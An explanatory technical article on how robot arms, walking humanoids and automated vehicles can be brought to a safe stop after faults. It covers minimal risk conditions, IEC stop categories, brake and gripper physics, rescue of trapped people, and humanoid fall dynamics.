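# Safe stopping and minimal-risk maneuvers after a robot or vehicle fault

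## Why stopping a machine is not always safe

A safe stop brings a machine to rest after something has gone wrong, without hurting anyone during the stop or afterwards. Designers of factory robots, walking robots and automated vehicles have to plan for one because these machines eventually lose a sensor, a computer or their power supply, or meet a situation their design cannot handle. The traditional plan is to switch the machine off. This is usually enough for a conveyor belt, but it is less suitable for a machine that holds something up, balances on two legs or shares a road with fast traffic.

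A power failure has different effects on an industrial arm on a fixed base, a humanoid robot walking across a warehouse, and an automated car in the middle lane of a highway. The arm's joints lose torque, but good brakes hold it in place. The remaining concern is the part in its gripper, or a person caught between the arm and a fixture. The humanoid falls over because it has actively controlled stability, meaning that it stays upright only while powered motors keep correcting its balance. With its computers off and nobody braking, the car could coast for more than a kilometer on a level road before stopping in a lane where other drivers don't expect an obstacle.

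Safety standards for industrial robots were developed around robot arms. ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which cover industrial robots and their work alongside people, assume a "fail-passive" safe state, meaning that a robot becomes safe by ceasing to act. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study, describes a humanoid work cell whose emergency stop deliberately leaves the power on, because cutting it would make a walking robot fall. No machinery standard yet governs how a legged machine should stop.

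### Faults, design limits and safe states

A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware, software or power that can stop a machine from working as designed, such as a dead radar sensor on a car. A machine has a functional insufficiency when it works as designed but its design cannot handle the situation it meets. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the levels of driving automation and gives the example of a system built to drive in freeway traffic jams that comes upon a crash scene and cannot find its way around it, even though nothing in the car has broken.

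A fault may disable the equipment needed for a good stop, whereas a functional insufficiency leaves the equipment intact, but the machine may have no sign that anything is wrong. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between internal faults and external hazards, such as a vehicle suddenly emerging from a blind spot. External hazards overlap only partly with functional insufficiencies, since a good design can cope with many such hazards.

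A machine is in a safe state when its remaining risk counts as acceptable. For example, a robot arm inside a locked fence is in a safe state when its motors are off, its brakes are on and its gripper is empty. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) gives the usual technical definitions: risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk. Some risk always remains, so someone has to choose how much is acceptable before a state can be called safe.

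A fail-safe system responds to a fault by stopping its function and entering a safe state. Many robot joints have brakes of this kind. A spring presses the brake shut and only an electric current holds it open, so a power cut closes it. A fail-operational system keeps performing a needed function after a fault, at least for a while. A car that loses its main electrical supply and steers to the roadside on a backup source is fail-operational. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) reviewed how researchers and automotive standards used such terms in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, and found that most gave no definition. They add "fail-degraded" for systems that carry on with reduced performance, and "fail-unsafe" for those that cannot maintain a safe state.

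These labels depend on the machine as well as the component. The spring-closed brake makes a fixed arm fail-safe, but the same brake in the knees of a walking humanoid would lock its legs in mid-stride and topple it. Fail-safe design needs a safe state that the machine can reach passively. A walking robot or a car at highway speed has no such state within immediate reach, so some part of it has to stay fail-operational for the seconds that the stop takes. For humanoids, according to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the emergency stop has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced, manages its contacts with the ground and guides it to a safe final position. Stopping then depends on an active function that can itself fail.

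### Energy, place and dependence

Cutting a machine's electrical supply does not remove the energy already stored in it. A 20-kilogram part held 1.5 meters above the floor has about 300 joules of potential energy (mass times gravity times height). A 1,500-kilogram car moving at 30 meters per second, or 108 kilometers per hour, has 675,000 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). Springs and compressed air also store energy. A pneumatic gripper that loses pressure may open and drop its load, while one with air trapped behind a valve may stay clamped on a person's hand. Releasing stored energy gently often requires power and control, which an abrupt shutdown removes.

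Where a machine stops can also create danger. A car stopped with its hazard lights on may be harmless on a wide shoulder but a serious hazard just past the crest of a hill. The right place to stop also depends on what has failed. Under the British Standards Institution's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in its vocabulary for automated vehicles, a highway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, the laser sensor it uses to see ahead, might stop at once, because it couldn't see ahead properly while looking for a better spot and an immediate stop at low speed carries little risk.

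Finally, people and things may depend on the machine to keep working. A powered hoist may stop with a patient suspended in it, or a motorized exoskeleton may stop when its wearer is halfway down a staircase. One of two arms carrying a sheet of glass may stop. A robotaxi may park in a lane that an ambulance needs. The robotaxi can cause harm without touching anyone, so an analysis that covers only collisions will miss this hazard.

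Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Braking hard in the lane quickly removes the car's kinetic energy but leaves the car in a dangerous place. If it continues to an exit, it can stop somewhere safer, but it spends more time moving with a damaged system.

### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the central term is the minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE International defined it in 2021 as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. At Level 3 of the SAE scale, the ADS may need a person to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4, it must reach an MRC by itself whenever one is necessary within its operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather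 and other conditions its makers designed it for.

After a fault, a Level 4 car might stop in its current path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive itself back to a depot. J3016 gives the example of a driverless vehicle that has a system failure in a city center, turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. The choice may depend on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place.

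All this assumes that the ADS still works. If the main power and then the backup fail, or the computers shut down completely, a separate vehicle function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count the result as a minimal risk condition. Two identical cars could therefore be stopped in the same lane with the same lights flashing, with only one in a minimal risk condition. An investigator can learn a good deal from this distinction, but it makes no difference to a driver coming up behind the cars.

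A minimal risk maneuver (MRM) leads to the minimal risk condition (MRC). The 2021 edition of J3016 has no entry for the MRM and uses "fallback" for the response as a whole. BSI's definition of the MRC also referred to fallback until April 2023, when BSI replaced the term with "minimal risk manoeuvre". ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of a standard on such maneuvers, connects the two terms by describing an MRM as the response by which an ADS performs automated fallback to reach an MRC.

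### What "minimal" promises

Read literally, "minimal risk" suggests the lowest possible risk. BSI's first definition, from January 2020, was close to this and described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June 2020, BSI had dropped that phrase and given the purpose as to "reduce the risk" of a crash. This is a much weaker standard, since almost any stop reduces some risk compared with continuing to drive without being able to detect the surroundings.

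The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, traces the ambiguity to a question that J3016 leaves open: minimal given which constraints? An *attainable* MRC, in Smith's terms, is the best state that can be reached given the limits of the road, the vehicle and the ADS itself. An *expected* MRC is the state that the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for weaknesses in the ADS. Smith tests the distinction on three stops in a live lane:

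- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane can be both the attainable and the expected condition.
- A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. Again the two coincide.
- A deer strike destroys critical sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the car still runs and the shoulder is there. The expected condition is the shoulder, and the ADS has failed to reach it.

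A little notation makes the relation plain. Let $A$ be the set of stopping places that the damaged ADS can still reach, and $E$ the set that a working ADS could reach in the same car on the same road. Let $R(s)$ be the total risk of stopping at place $s$, treated for simplicity as the same in both cases. Every place in $A$ is also in $E$, so

$$\min_{s \in A} R(s) \ge \min_{s \in E} R(s).$$

The lowest risk a damaged system can attain may be well above what a better-equipped system could have attained. Leaving out the backup power supply shrinks $A$ but does not change $E$. If "minimal" refers to $A$, a manufacturer can make the definition easier to meet by leaving out equipment that would make the car safer.

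Smith argues that if an MRC is whatever state the ADS can manage, every ADS that stops at all achieves one, so every such system qualifies as Level 4 and Level 3 disappears. Smith proposes a minimum requirement that the expected MRC lie outside the active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. This would require somebody to decide where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, as Smith concedes. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But J3016 already needs the same boundary to define a failure mitigation strategy, so this objection applies about as much to the existing text as to the proposal.

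A state is acceptable only if its risk $R(s)$ falls below some threshold, and even the smallest available risk can exceed it. In Smith's example of a broken driveshaft, the car has done all it can but is still standing in heavy traffic. Stolte and colleagues therefore distinguish the minimal risk condition (MRC) from the safe state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes their reason, that an MRC "may exceed the accepted risk threshold". J3016 was not meant to supply that threshold. The catalog entry for the current revision, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), describes the document as a taxonomy and "not a safety standard".

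Regulators have begun to use the more modest term "mitigated risk" in place of "minimal risk". In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation and a parallel global technical regulation on automated driving (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Drafting papers for the rules, summarized by the tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The rules set the test of acceptability separately, by requiring manufacturers to show that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026).

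"Mitigated" is the more accurate word, but it does not specify where a car may stop. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that the draft reporting rules covered failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not cases where a car reached one in an unsafe location. The draft also did not define an unsafe location.

### Stopping, staying stopped and moving again

Stopping can be the wrong decision. A humanoid in a fast run or a sharp turn may be unable to stop on its feet, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) argues that forcing an upright stop can then be worse than a controlled fall. In *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres*, Flaherty gives the example of a car that has a core system fail on a motorway and could either pull over or continue at a lower speed. The article is about BSI Flex 1888, a guide to choosing maneuvers and stopping places. According to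 BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles*, the guide weighs the risk of the maneuver together with the risk of the surroundings, so a very safe parking spot does not automatically justify a dangerous drive to reach it.

Staying stopped needs its own justification because the risk changes while the machine stands still, and a stop that is sensible for thirty seconds may be a poor choice for an hour. A humanoid uses battery power to stay upright. A car in a live lane meets new traffic every minute, and its passengers may decide to get out and walk. Under J3016, reaching the minimal risk condition (MRC) concludes the fallback, but the definition sets no limit on how long the condition may last.

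Moving again is a third decision, and it may require information that the first two did not. The fault may still be present, or someone may have walked in front of the car or be lying under it. Before authorizing movement, the ADS or a remote operator (a person at a distance who advises, authorizes or sometimes drives) has to confirm that the path is clear and that the original reason for stopping no longer applies. *Automated vehicles* (2026) is about this transition out of a minimal risk condition.

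*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* reports that ISO/TR 4804, an earlier technical report on automated driving, describes the minimal risk maneuver as a capability for moving a vehicle *between* minimal risk conditions. Under that definition, a car that stops in its lane and then creeps to the shoulder is still carrying out a safety maneuver, which could easily lead people to assume that the second movement needs no new check. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then set off for the roadside with the pedestrian underneath.

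## A robot arm holding a load: the three stop categories

An arm on a fixed base is the simplest machine for showing how stopping, staying stopped and moving again differ. Suppose an arm is swinging a 10-kilogram casting from a conveyor to a fixture when a stop command arrives. Each joint has an electric motor, a gearbox and a spring-closed brake. The arm's response depends on the stop category its designer chose for that command.

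The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then removes their power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors but leaves the power on afterwards. A second standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines the matching functions of a motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, pair the two standards. For an arm with brakes, the pairing works out like this:

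| Stop category | Drive function | When motor torque ends | What then holds the arm | To resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe torque off (STO) | At once | Brakes | Reset, restore motor power, start |
| 1 | Safe stop 1 (SS1), ending in STO | Once the arm is at rest | Brakes | Reset, restore motor power, start |
| 2 | Safe stop 2 (SS2), ending in safe operating stop (SOS) | It continues | Motors, with a monitor checking the position | Clear the stop and continue from the same position |

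### The same casting, stopped three ways

In normal operation, the drive turns the motor by switching current through its windings in rapid pulses. One common form of STO blocks those pulses, so the motor stops producing torque. STO does not brake the motor, so a motor with no load would coast to rest, while a joint holding up a weight would begin to drop. For load-bearing axes that people can reach, Werner and colleagues generally regard a holding brake as the minimum.

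A category 0 stop also cuts the current to the brakes, which makes them close. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, according to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light industrial arms. A wrist joint may stop well before the shoulder joint, which carries the whole arm. The gripper can therefore leave its programmed path, and the casting may hit a fixture that the path would have avoided.

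In a category 1 stop, the controller slows all the joints together, which keeps the gripper on its path. Once the arm is at rest, the brakes close, and STO then removes the torque. The load stays supported if the controller waits for the brakes to grip before cutting the torque.

Category 2 begins in the same way, but the motors keep holding the arm. During a safe operating stop (SOS), the drive supplies the torque needed to resist outside forces, while a monitor checks that the arm stays within a set distance of where it stopped. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* explains that the company's arms fall back on a category 0 stop if they move during this stop. Category 2 suits tasks where a worker has to reach in and measure a part without the machine losing its position.

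The labels are less uniform in practice than the table suggests. According to a footnote in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's category 2 stops may be either SS1 or SS2. Werner and colleagues warn that drives can behave differently even when their manuals use the same abbreviations, so an engineer has to read the manual for the particular drive.

### How far the load falls

A brake needs time to close because the magnetic field in its coil has to fade before the spring can press the friction surfaces together. In a category 0 stop, nothing holds the load during this delay.

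The following figures are illustrative. Treat the casting as a 10-kilogram point load at the end of a weightless, horizontal link 1 meter long. The link is at rest when the torque disappears, and the brake grips 0.1 seconds later. Over such a short distance the load falls almost freely:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 9.8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.05\ \text{m}, \qquad v = gt \approx 1\ \text{m/s}.$$

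The casting has dropped about 5 centimeters and is moving at about 1 meter per second when the brake grips. It then keeps falling for a while, since the brake has to carry its weight and also absorb its speed. Let $k$ be the brake's torque divided by the torque that the load exerts on the joint, which is about 98 newton-meters here. Only the surplus, $k-1$ times the load's torque, slows the casting down. The total drop is

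$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 \cdot \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

With a brake twice as strong as the load ($k=2$), the casting falls about 10 centimeters. With $k=1.3$, it falls about 21 centimeters. The delay matters even more than the brake's strength because the drop grows with the square of the delay. Closing the brake in 0.05 seconds would cut either figure to a quarter. If the arm was already lowering the casting at 1 meter per second, the casting would reach 2 meters per second before the brake gripped, quadrupling its kinetic energy. This model leaves out gearbox friction and motor inertia, which slow the fall, and the arm's own weight, which adds to the load.

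The value of 1.3 comes from a test that Werner and colleagues recommend. With the brake closed, the motor pushes against it with 1.3 times the highest load torque, and the brake passes if the load stays within its permitted range. A brake that only just passed would let the casting in the example fall more than four times as far as it falls during the closing delay alone. Holding a load still and stopping a moving one depend on somewhat different physical properties, so a brake can pass this test while its stopping distance slowly grows. The guide therefore adds a second test, at least once a year, in which the brake stops a moving axis and the machine measures how far it overruns.

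Wear or oil can reduce a motor brake's torque until the axis sinks or falls, according to an information sheet on vertical axes and jointed-arm robots from DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers. In the sheet's 2012 edition, which Werner and colleagues reprint, the precautions increase with a person's exposure. If workers only reach under the axis briefly with their hands or arms, the machine should test its brake automatically at least once every eight hours or every shift. If the work requires people to stay underneath, DGUV calls for a redundant means of holding the load, such as a second brake.

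### Removing power or keeping control

The advantage of a category 0 stop is that it only requires the drive to stop sending pulses and the springs to close the brakes. A controlled stop also needs a working controller, sound power electronics and a supply of energy. Werner and colleagues explain that, apart from STO, a drive's safety functions mostly monitor an ordinary motor control system that has no backup. If that system develops a fault, the motor may brake weakly, fail to brake or even accelerate. The drive often cannot identify the cause, so STO is usually the only possible response. As of 2019, Werner and colleagues knew of no drive with redundant control and power stages.

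A mains failure exposes the same weakness. Some drives power their electronics from an internal store of charge, and can use it, along with energy recovered from the slowing motor, to finish a controlled stop. Others power their electronics from the mains, so the motor loses torque as soon as the mains fail, and a load on a vertical axis drops even if the drive offers SS1, SS2 and SOS. A backup supply for the electronics alone wouldn't give the motors the energy to hold a weight indefinitely, so the arm still needs its brakes.

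A controlled stop keeps the arm on its path and reduces wear on its brakes. Festo, a German automation company, warns in the manual for one of its belt-driven axes that the motor's holding brakes are suited to holding a load at rest and wear if they have to stop a moving one. German test rules for emergency brakes on linear axes require a brake to survive 1,000,000 operations under a static load but only 2,000 under a dynamic one, according to Werner and colleagues. A machine that made three hard stops a day would reach 2,000 in less than two years. These are minimum figures for passing a test, and they apply to a different kind of brake from those in most arms, but they show why engineers don't want to rely on brakes for everyday stops.

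Some versions of SS1 combine the two approaches. In the time-controlled version, SS1-t, the drive starts to brake and STO follows after a fixed delay, whatever happens in between. In the ramp-monitored version, SS1-r, a monitor tracks the motor's deceleration and triggers STO as soon as it leaves the permitted range.

An arm's gripper is moving at 1 meter per second and should stop in 0.5 seconds, over 25 centimeters (these numbers are also illustrative). A controller fault makes the arm speed up at 2 meters per second squared instead of slowing down at that rate. With SS1-t and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the gripper travels 75 centimeters and reaches 2 meters per second before STO acts. If SS1-r detects the error after 0.05 seconds, the gripper has traveled about 5 centimeters and is moving at 1.1 meters per second, so the brakes have less than a third as much kinetic energy to absorb. Werner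 and colleagues consider ramp monitoring essential for a sugar centrifuge, where a drum weighing tons could break loose if a faulty drive sped it up.

For an arm with sound brakes, a category 1 stop with a monitored ramp is the better default. It gives a controlled stop when the controller works and adds little delay when the controller doesn't. But its backup is a category 0 stop, with the same delay before the brakes close, the same drop and the same dependence on the brakes. A designer who specifies category 1 everywhere still has to make category 0 acceptable, which is possible for a fixed arm but much harder for a robot that has to balance.

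### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and this should be rare. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light curtain, which may happen many times in a shift as part of ordinary work.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard known as ISO 13850, requires the emergency-stop function to be available at all times, override every other operation and respond to a single human action. The stop must not create additional hazards. The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague in danger has no time to work out whether the arm will drop its casting, so the designer has to do so beforehand.

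For the same reason, the designer chooses the category, not the operator. An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to the European edition of IEC 60204-1, as quoted in a manual from the Danish motor maker JVL. *Stop categories*, by the German drive maker Lenze, rules out category 2 for emergencies. The restriction makes sense because category 2 leaves the motors live, so the arm stays still only if the drive keeps working, and in an emergency the drive may be what has failed.

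ISO 13850 notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep running after the motors lose power, since an electromagnet without power would release the steel part it holds. An emergency stop also doesn't make the wiring safe to touch, because dangerous voltages can remain at the motor terminals after STO. An electrician has to isolate the machine separately.

Two large manufacturers apply these rules differently. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last revised in May 2026, assigns category 1 to the emergency stop and category 2 to the stop triggered by a light curtain or scanner, which the company calls a safeguard stop. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault, the stop is category 1 or 0. ABB generally uses lower category numbers by default. Its *Safety manual for robot* (2020) lists category 0 for emergency stops and category 1 for protective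 stops. Customers can change both defaults, but category 2 is available only on certain arms with the newer OmniCore controller.

ABB's *Product manual* (2015) for the IRB 2600, a mid-sized arm, also has category 0 as the default for an emergency stop, but it recommends category 1 because that causes less wear and the robot needs fewer steps to return to production. ABB probably chose category 0 as the default because a manufacturer can't know what surrounds each arm it sells, and category 0 assumes the least about the controller. An installer who knows the cell can then choose category 1. Universal Robots sells arms that often work next to people and stop for them frequently, so a stop that lets the arm resume immediately is clearly attractive. As a result of these different choices, identical red buttons can produce different movements. The ABB manual refers readers to the plant's documentation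 for how their robot will stop.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the third edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for robot arms, has separate clauses on emergency, protective and normal stops. Other clauses cover holding position, loss of or change in power, and restart and reset. The standard incorporates ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 by reference, including their rules on emergency stops. The annex that links it to European machinery law lists the clauses on holding position and power loss under failure of the power supply, so an arm that goes limp in a blackout would be hard to reconcile with those clauses.

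The normal stop is for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the new standard makes it a safety function, and the arm should perform it without unintentionally releasing its load. One aim is to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Universal Robots counts 15 named safety functions in the new edition, up from four in the 2011 edition. The payload's mass and center of gravity also become safety parameters, because a controller with the wrong mass for the casting will miscalculate the torque needed for a controlled stop.

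### What the gripper does

The arm's brakes lock its joints, but holding the casting also depends on every part between the brake and the load, including gears, belts, bolts and the gripper's jaws. According to Festo's manual for its toothed-belt axis, the load drops if the belt breaks, so a brake on the motor may not be enough and the installer may need separate latches or bolts.

A gripper's response to a loss of power or air depends on its design. In a spring-closed pneumatic gripper, air opens the jaws and a spring shuts them, so a burst hose leaves the part clamped. Some models also use air to help close the jaws, so after a failure they hold the part with only the weaker force of the spring. A self-locking electric gripper moves its jaws through a worm gear or a fine screw thread that the jaws can't drive backwards. It keeps its position without power, but it can't tighten again if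 a soft part shifts or gives way. A pneumatic gripper with neither a closing spring nor a self-locking mechanism may open.

A vacuum gripper can hold a load for only a limited time after its pump stops. A check valve closes to trap the vacuum in the suction cups, and a reservoir adds volume so that leaks weaken the vacuum more slowly. Suppose that four cups, each 5 centimeters across, hold the casting at 60 kilopascals below the surrounding air pressure. Together they can carry about 470 newtons, nearly five times the casting's weight of 98 newtons. If leaks halve the vacuum every minute, the casting falls after a little over two minutes. A reservoir that increases the total volume tenfold extends this to more than 20 minutes. Two minutes is plenty of time for the arm to stop, but in about that time someone might also walk over to look at the part and be under it when it falls.

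The force on the gripper depends on how the arm stops. In the falling-load example, a brake with $k$ times the load's torque makes the gripper carry $k$ times the casting's weight until the fall ends. Raising $k$ from 2 to 3 shortens the fall from 10 centimeters to about 7, but increases the pull on the gripper from 196 newtons to 294. A stronger brake can therefore protect someone below from the arm and still cause the gripper to drop the part. A category 1 stop largely avoids this trade-off, because the controller can limit the deceleration to what the gripper can withstand.

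ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine. A companion standard, ISO 10218-2, covers the complete application, including the gripper and the part. The arm maker alone cannot establish that the arm, gripper and part stop safely together, so the integrator who builds the cell has to show this.

### A person pinned by a stopped arm

Holding the arm where it stopped is the wrong aim if it stopped against someone's chest. A category 2 stop may be the worst case, because under SOS the motors resist the person's push as they would any other outside force. Brakes aren't much better. In the illustrative arm, with a brake that can hold 1.3 times the load's torque, a person trapped under the casting would have to push with about 226 newtons to overcome both the brake and the weight. That is roughly the force needed to lift 23 kilograms, and the person may be lying down and short of breath.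 Gearbox friction would add to the force needed.

ISO 13850 addresses part of this problem by requiring that an emergency stop not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. It also allows an emergency stop to trigger movements such as a reversal. Backing the arm away a few centimeters could relieve the pressure at once, if the arm retraces its path and nobody is behind it.

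Otherwise somebody has to release the brakes. A spring-closed brake needs current to open, so the release needs a power supply that stays on after the stop. According to ABB, an emergency stop on the IRB 2600 disconnects all power except to the manual brake-release circuits. Typically, a rescuer holds down a button for one joint, which sends current to that brake's coil and lets the joint turn freely until the button is released. Some brakes also have a mechanical lever that releases them without electricity, which is useful if the whole building has lost power.

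Releasing a joint's brake can let the arm fall. Until then, the brake carries the weight of the arm and the casting, and the trapped person feels only whatever squeeze remained when the arm stopped. Afterwards the whole weight can come down on them, and industrial arms usually weigh many times their payload. Rescuers therefore need to support the arm with a hoist or sling first, and then release a joint that lets it swing sideways instead of down. ISO 10218-1:2025 covers moving the robot without drive power, both in a clause of its own and in its requirements for the instruction handbook. But the procedure is hard to work out in a hurry, so a handbook will help only if workers have practiced it.

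Driving the arm away with its own motors, though it may look quicker, requires someone to reset the emergency stop and trust a control system that may have caused the accident. A command in the wrong direction would press the arm harder against the person. The rules on resetting make it less likely that the arm moves under power by mistake. Under ISO 13850, the stop remains in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. Werner and colleagues add that the reset should be possible only where someone gave the stop command, so that the person resetting it can check from there that the danger zone is clear. On the ABB arm, the operator must reset the emergency stop button and then press a second button, marked Motors On, before the robot can return to normal operation.

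Protective stops have had looser rules. A Universal Robots arm can be configured to resume from a safeguard stop either automatically or after a manual reset. Automatic restart is reasonable if the sensor covers the whole area the arm can reach. If a worker can step through a light curtain and stand behind it, the curtain clears and the arm can restart with the worker still in reach. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires a safety-rated interlock on starting and restarting, which the 2011 edition did not explicitly require. The company plans to have its new arms certified to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Arms already in use will keep their original certification.

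## A humanoid robot that falls when its power is cut

A fixed robot arm stays where its brakes stop it because its base is bolted to the floor. A humanoid can lock every joint with the same kind of brakes and still topple. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the final report of an IEEE study group, concludes that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. ISO applies the term "actively controlled stability" to any robot that could lose its balance without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels.

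### About one second to fall

The simplest model of a robot losing its balance is an inverted pendulum: a point mass $m$ on top of a weightless rod of length $l$ that pivots freely at the floor. Once the rod leans by an angle $\theta$, gravity turns it further over, and the effect grows with the lean:

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta \approx \frac{\theta}{\tau^2}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}.$$

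The approximation holds for small angles, in radians. A robot that starts at rest with a lean of $\theta_0$ then falls according to

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cosh(t/\tau).$$

After the first few tenths of a second, the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 in every interval of length $\tau$.

A 68-kilogram robot with its center of mass 0.9 meters above the floor is a typical size, since Prather and Keller put the average current humanoid at 66 kilograms and 163 centimeters tall. For this robot, $\tau$ is 0.30 seconds. To go from a lean of 2° to 30°, $\cosh(t/\tau)$ has to reach 15, which takes $3.4\tau$, or about one second. The rest of the fall takes roughly another 0.35 seconds. By then the center of mass has dropped 0.9 meters, releasing $mgl = 68 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 600$ joules.

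The model leaves out a good deal. It describes a robot whose ankles have gone limp. A rigid statue leaning 2° would rock back upright, because its mass would move only 3 centimeters and still be above its feet. If the robot's knees also give way, it drops sooner and lands closer to its feet, while friction in the gearboxes slows the fall. A real robot also has mass from its feet to its head. A uniform rod with the same center of mass falls about 15% more slowly than the point mass, but its top hits the floor at about 7 meters per second, compared with 4 for the point mass. The small-angle approximation matters less, overstating gravity's effect by about 5% at 30°.

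A walking robot falls faster. If its mass is moving forward at 1 meter per second with the same 2° lean, the lean passes 30° in about a third of a second unless a foot catches the robot. A person standing nearby could hardly react in that time, let alone get out of the way.

### Four alternatives to cutting the power

| Response | What must still work | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still in a balanced stance | Balance sensors, computer and leg motors, with battery power for as long as the robot stands | A dead battery, crashed computer, failed leg motor or faulty tilt sensor |
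| Take a recovery step, then stand | The same equipment, with enough motor power to swing a leg quickly | The same faults, a weakened motor, an obstacle or a slippery floor |
| Kneel or sit, then remove torque | Sensors, computer and leg motors for a few seconds, on the main battery or a small reserve | A crashed computer, a failed hip or knee motor, or a fall already under way |
| Fall in a chosen direction, with less impact | Tilt and joint sensors, computer, battery and most motors for under a second | Total power loss or a crashed computer |

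**Standing still** is the least disruptive response, but how quickly a robot can do it depends on when in the stride the command arrives. With both feet down, the robot can slow quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The study, by engineers at Siemens, tentatively likens its robot's standing halt to a category 1 stop. But a category 1 stop ends with the power off, so a robot that keeps standing under power seems closer to category 2, which the rules don't allow for an emergency stop.

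In the pendulum model, a recovery step brings the robot's mass to rest above the new foothold if the foot lands on the capture point. For a mass moving forward at speed $v$, this point is a distance $v\tau$ ahead of the mass. For the example robot, that distance is 30 centimeters at 1 meter per second. At 3 meters per second it is 90 centimeters, about the length of the robot's legs, so the robot will probably need several steps and a lot of clear floor.

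**Kneeling or sitting** lets the robot finish with its power off. A robot resting on its knees and shins can stay there without torque, so lowering the body and then cutting the power would match category 1. Lowering its center of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 meters also reduces the energy of any later fall from 600 joules to about 270. If the robot draws 500 watts for three seconds (an illustrative figure), it uses 1,500 joules, less than half a watt-hour, so a small reserve battery could cover the loss of the main one. The reserve battery would not help if the computer crashed. The robot also needs to avoid kneeling on someone who has fallen at its feet.

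When the robot can't stay up, its only remaining option is a **controlled fall**. The robot can bend its legs to lower its center of mass before impact, or turn to land on a strong part of its body. Falling away from a person is harder, because it also needs sensors that locate people and keep working while it tips.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

To choose among these responses, a robot must estimate whether it can still stop upright. Two research groups have trained neural networks to make this estimate for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

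*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* covers a single task, in which the G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. The researchers recorded the robot's movements and replayed them in a simulator, where a fallback controller tried to bring the robot to a standing pose from many moments in the task. On five recorded runs not used in training, the network identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments. But it also flagged 30% of the safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would get little work done.

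In most of the unsafe moments in this task, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something while moving to the standing pose, because the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings. A stop can therefore swing an arm into someone even if the robot keeps its balance. In simulations with more floor friction than usual, the network caught 74.7% of unsafe moments, down from 88.8%, because the feet gripped where they would otherwise have slipped slightly, and the robot tripped.

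*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* adds a decision about whether to attempt an upright stop. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and a second estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favorable for the last five readings, which span about a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, in which the motors resist movement without trying to hold a pose, and the robot drops to the ground.

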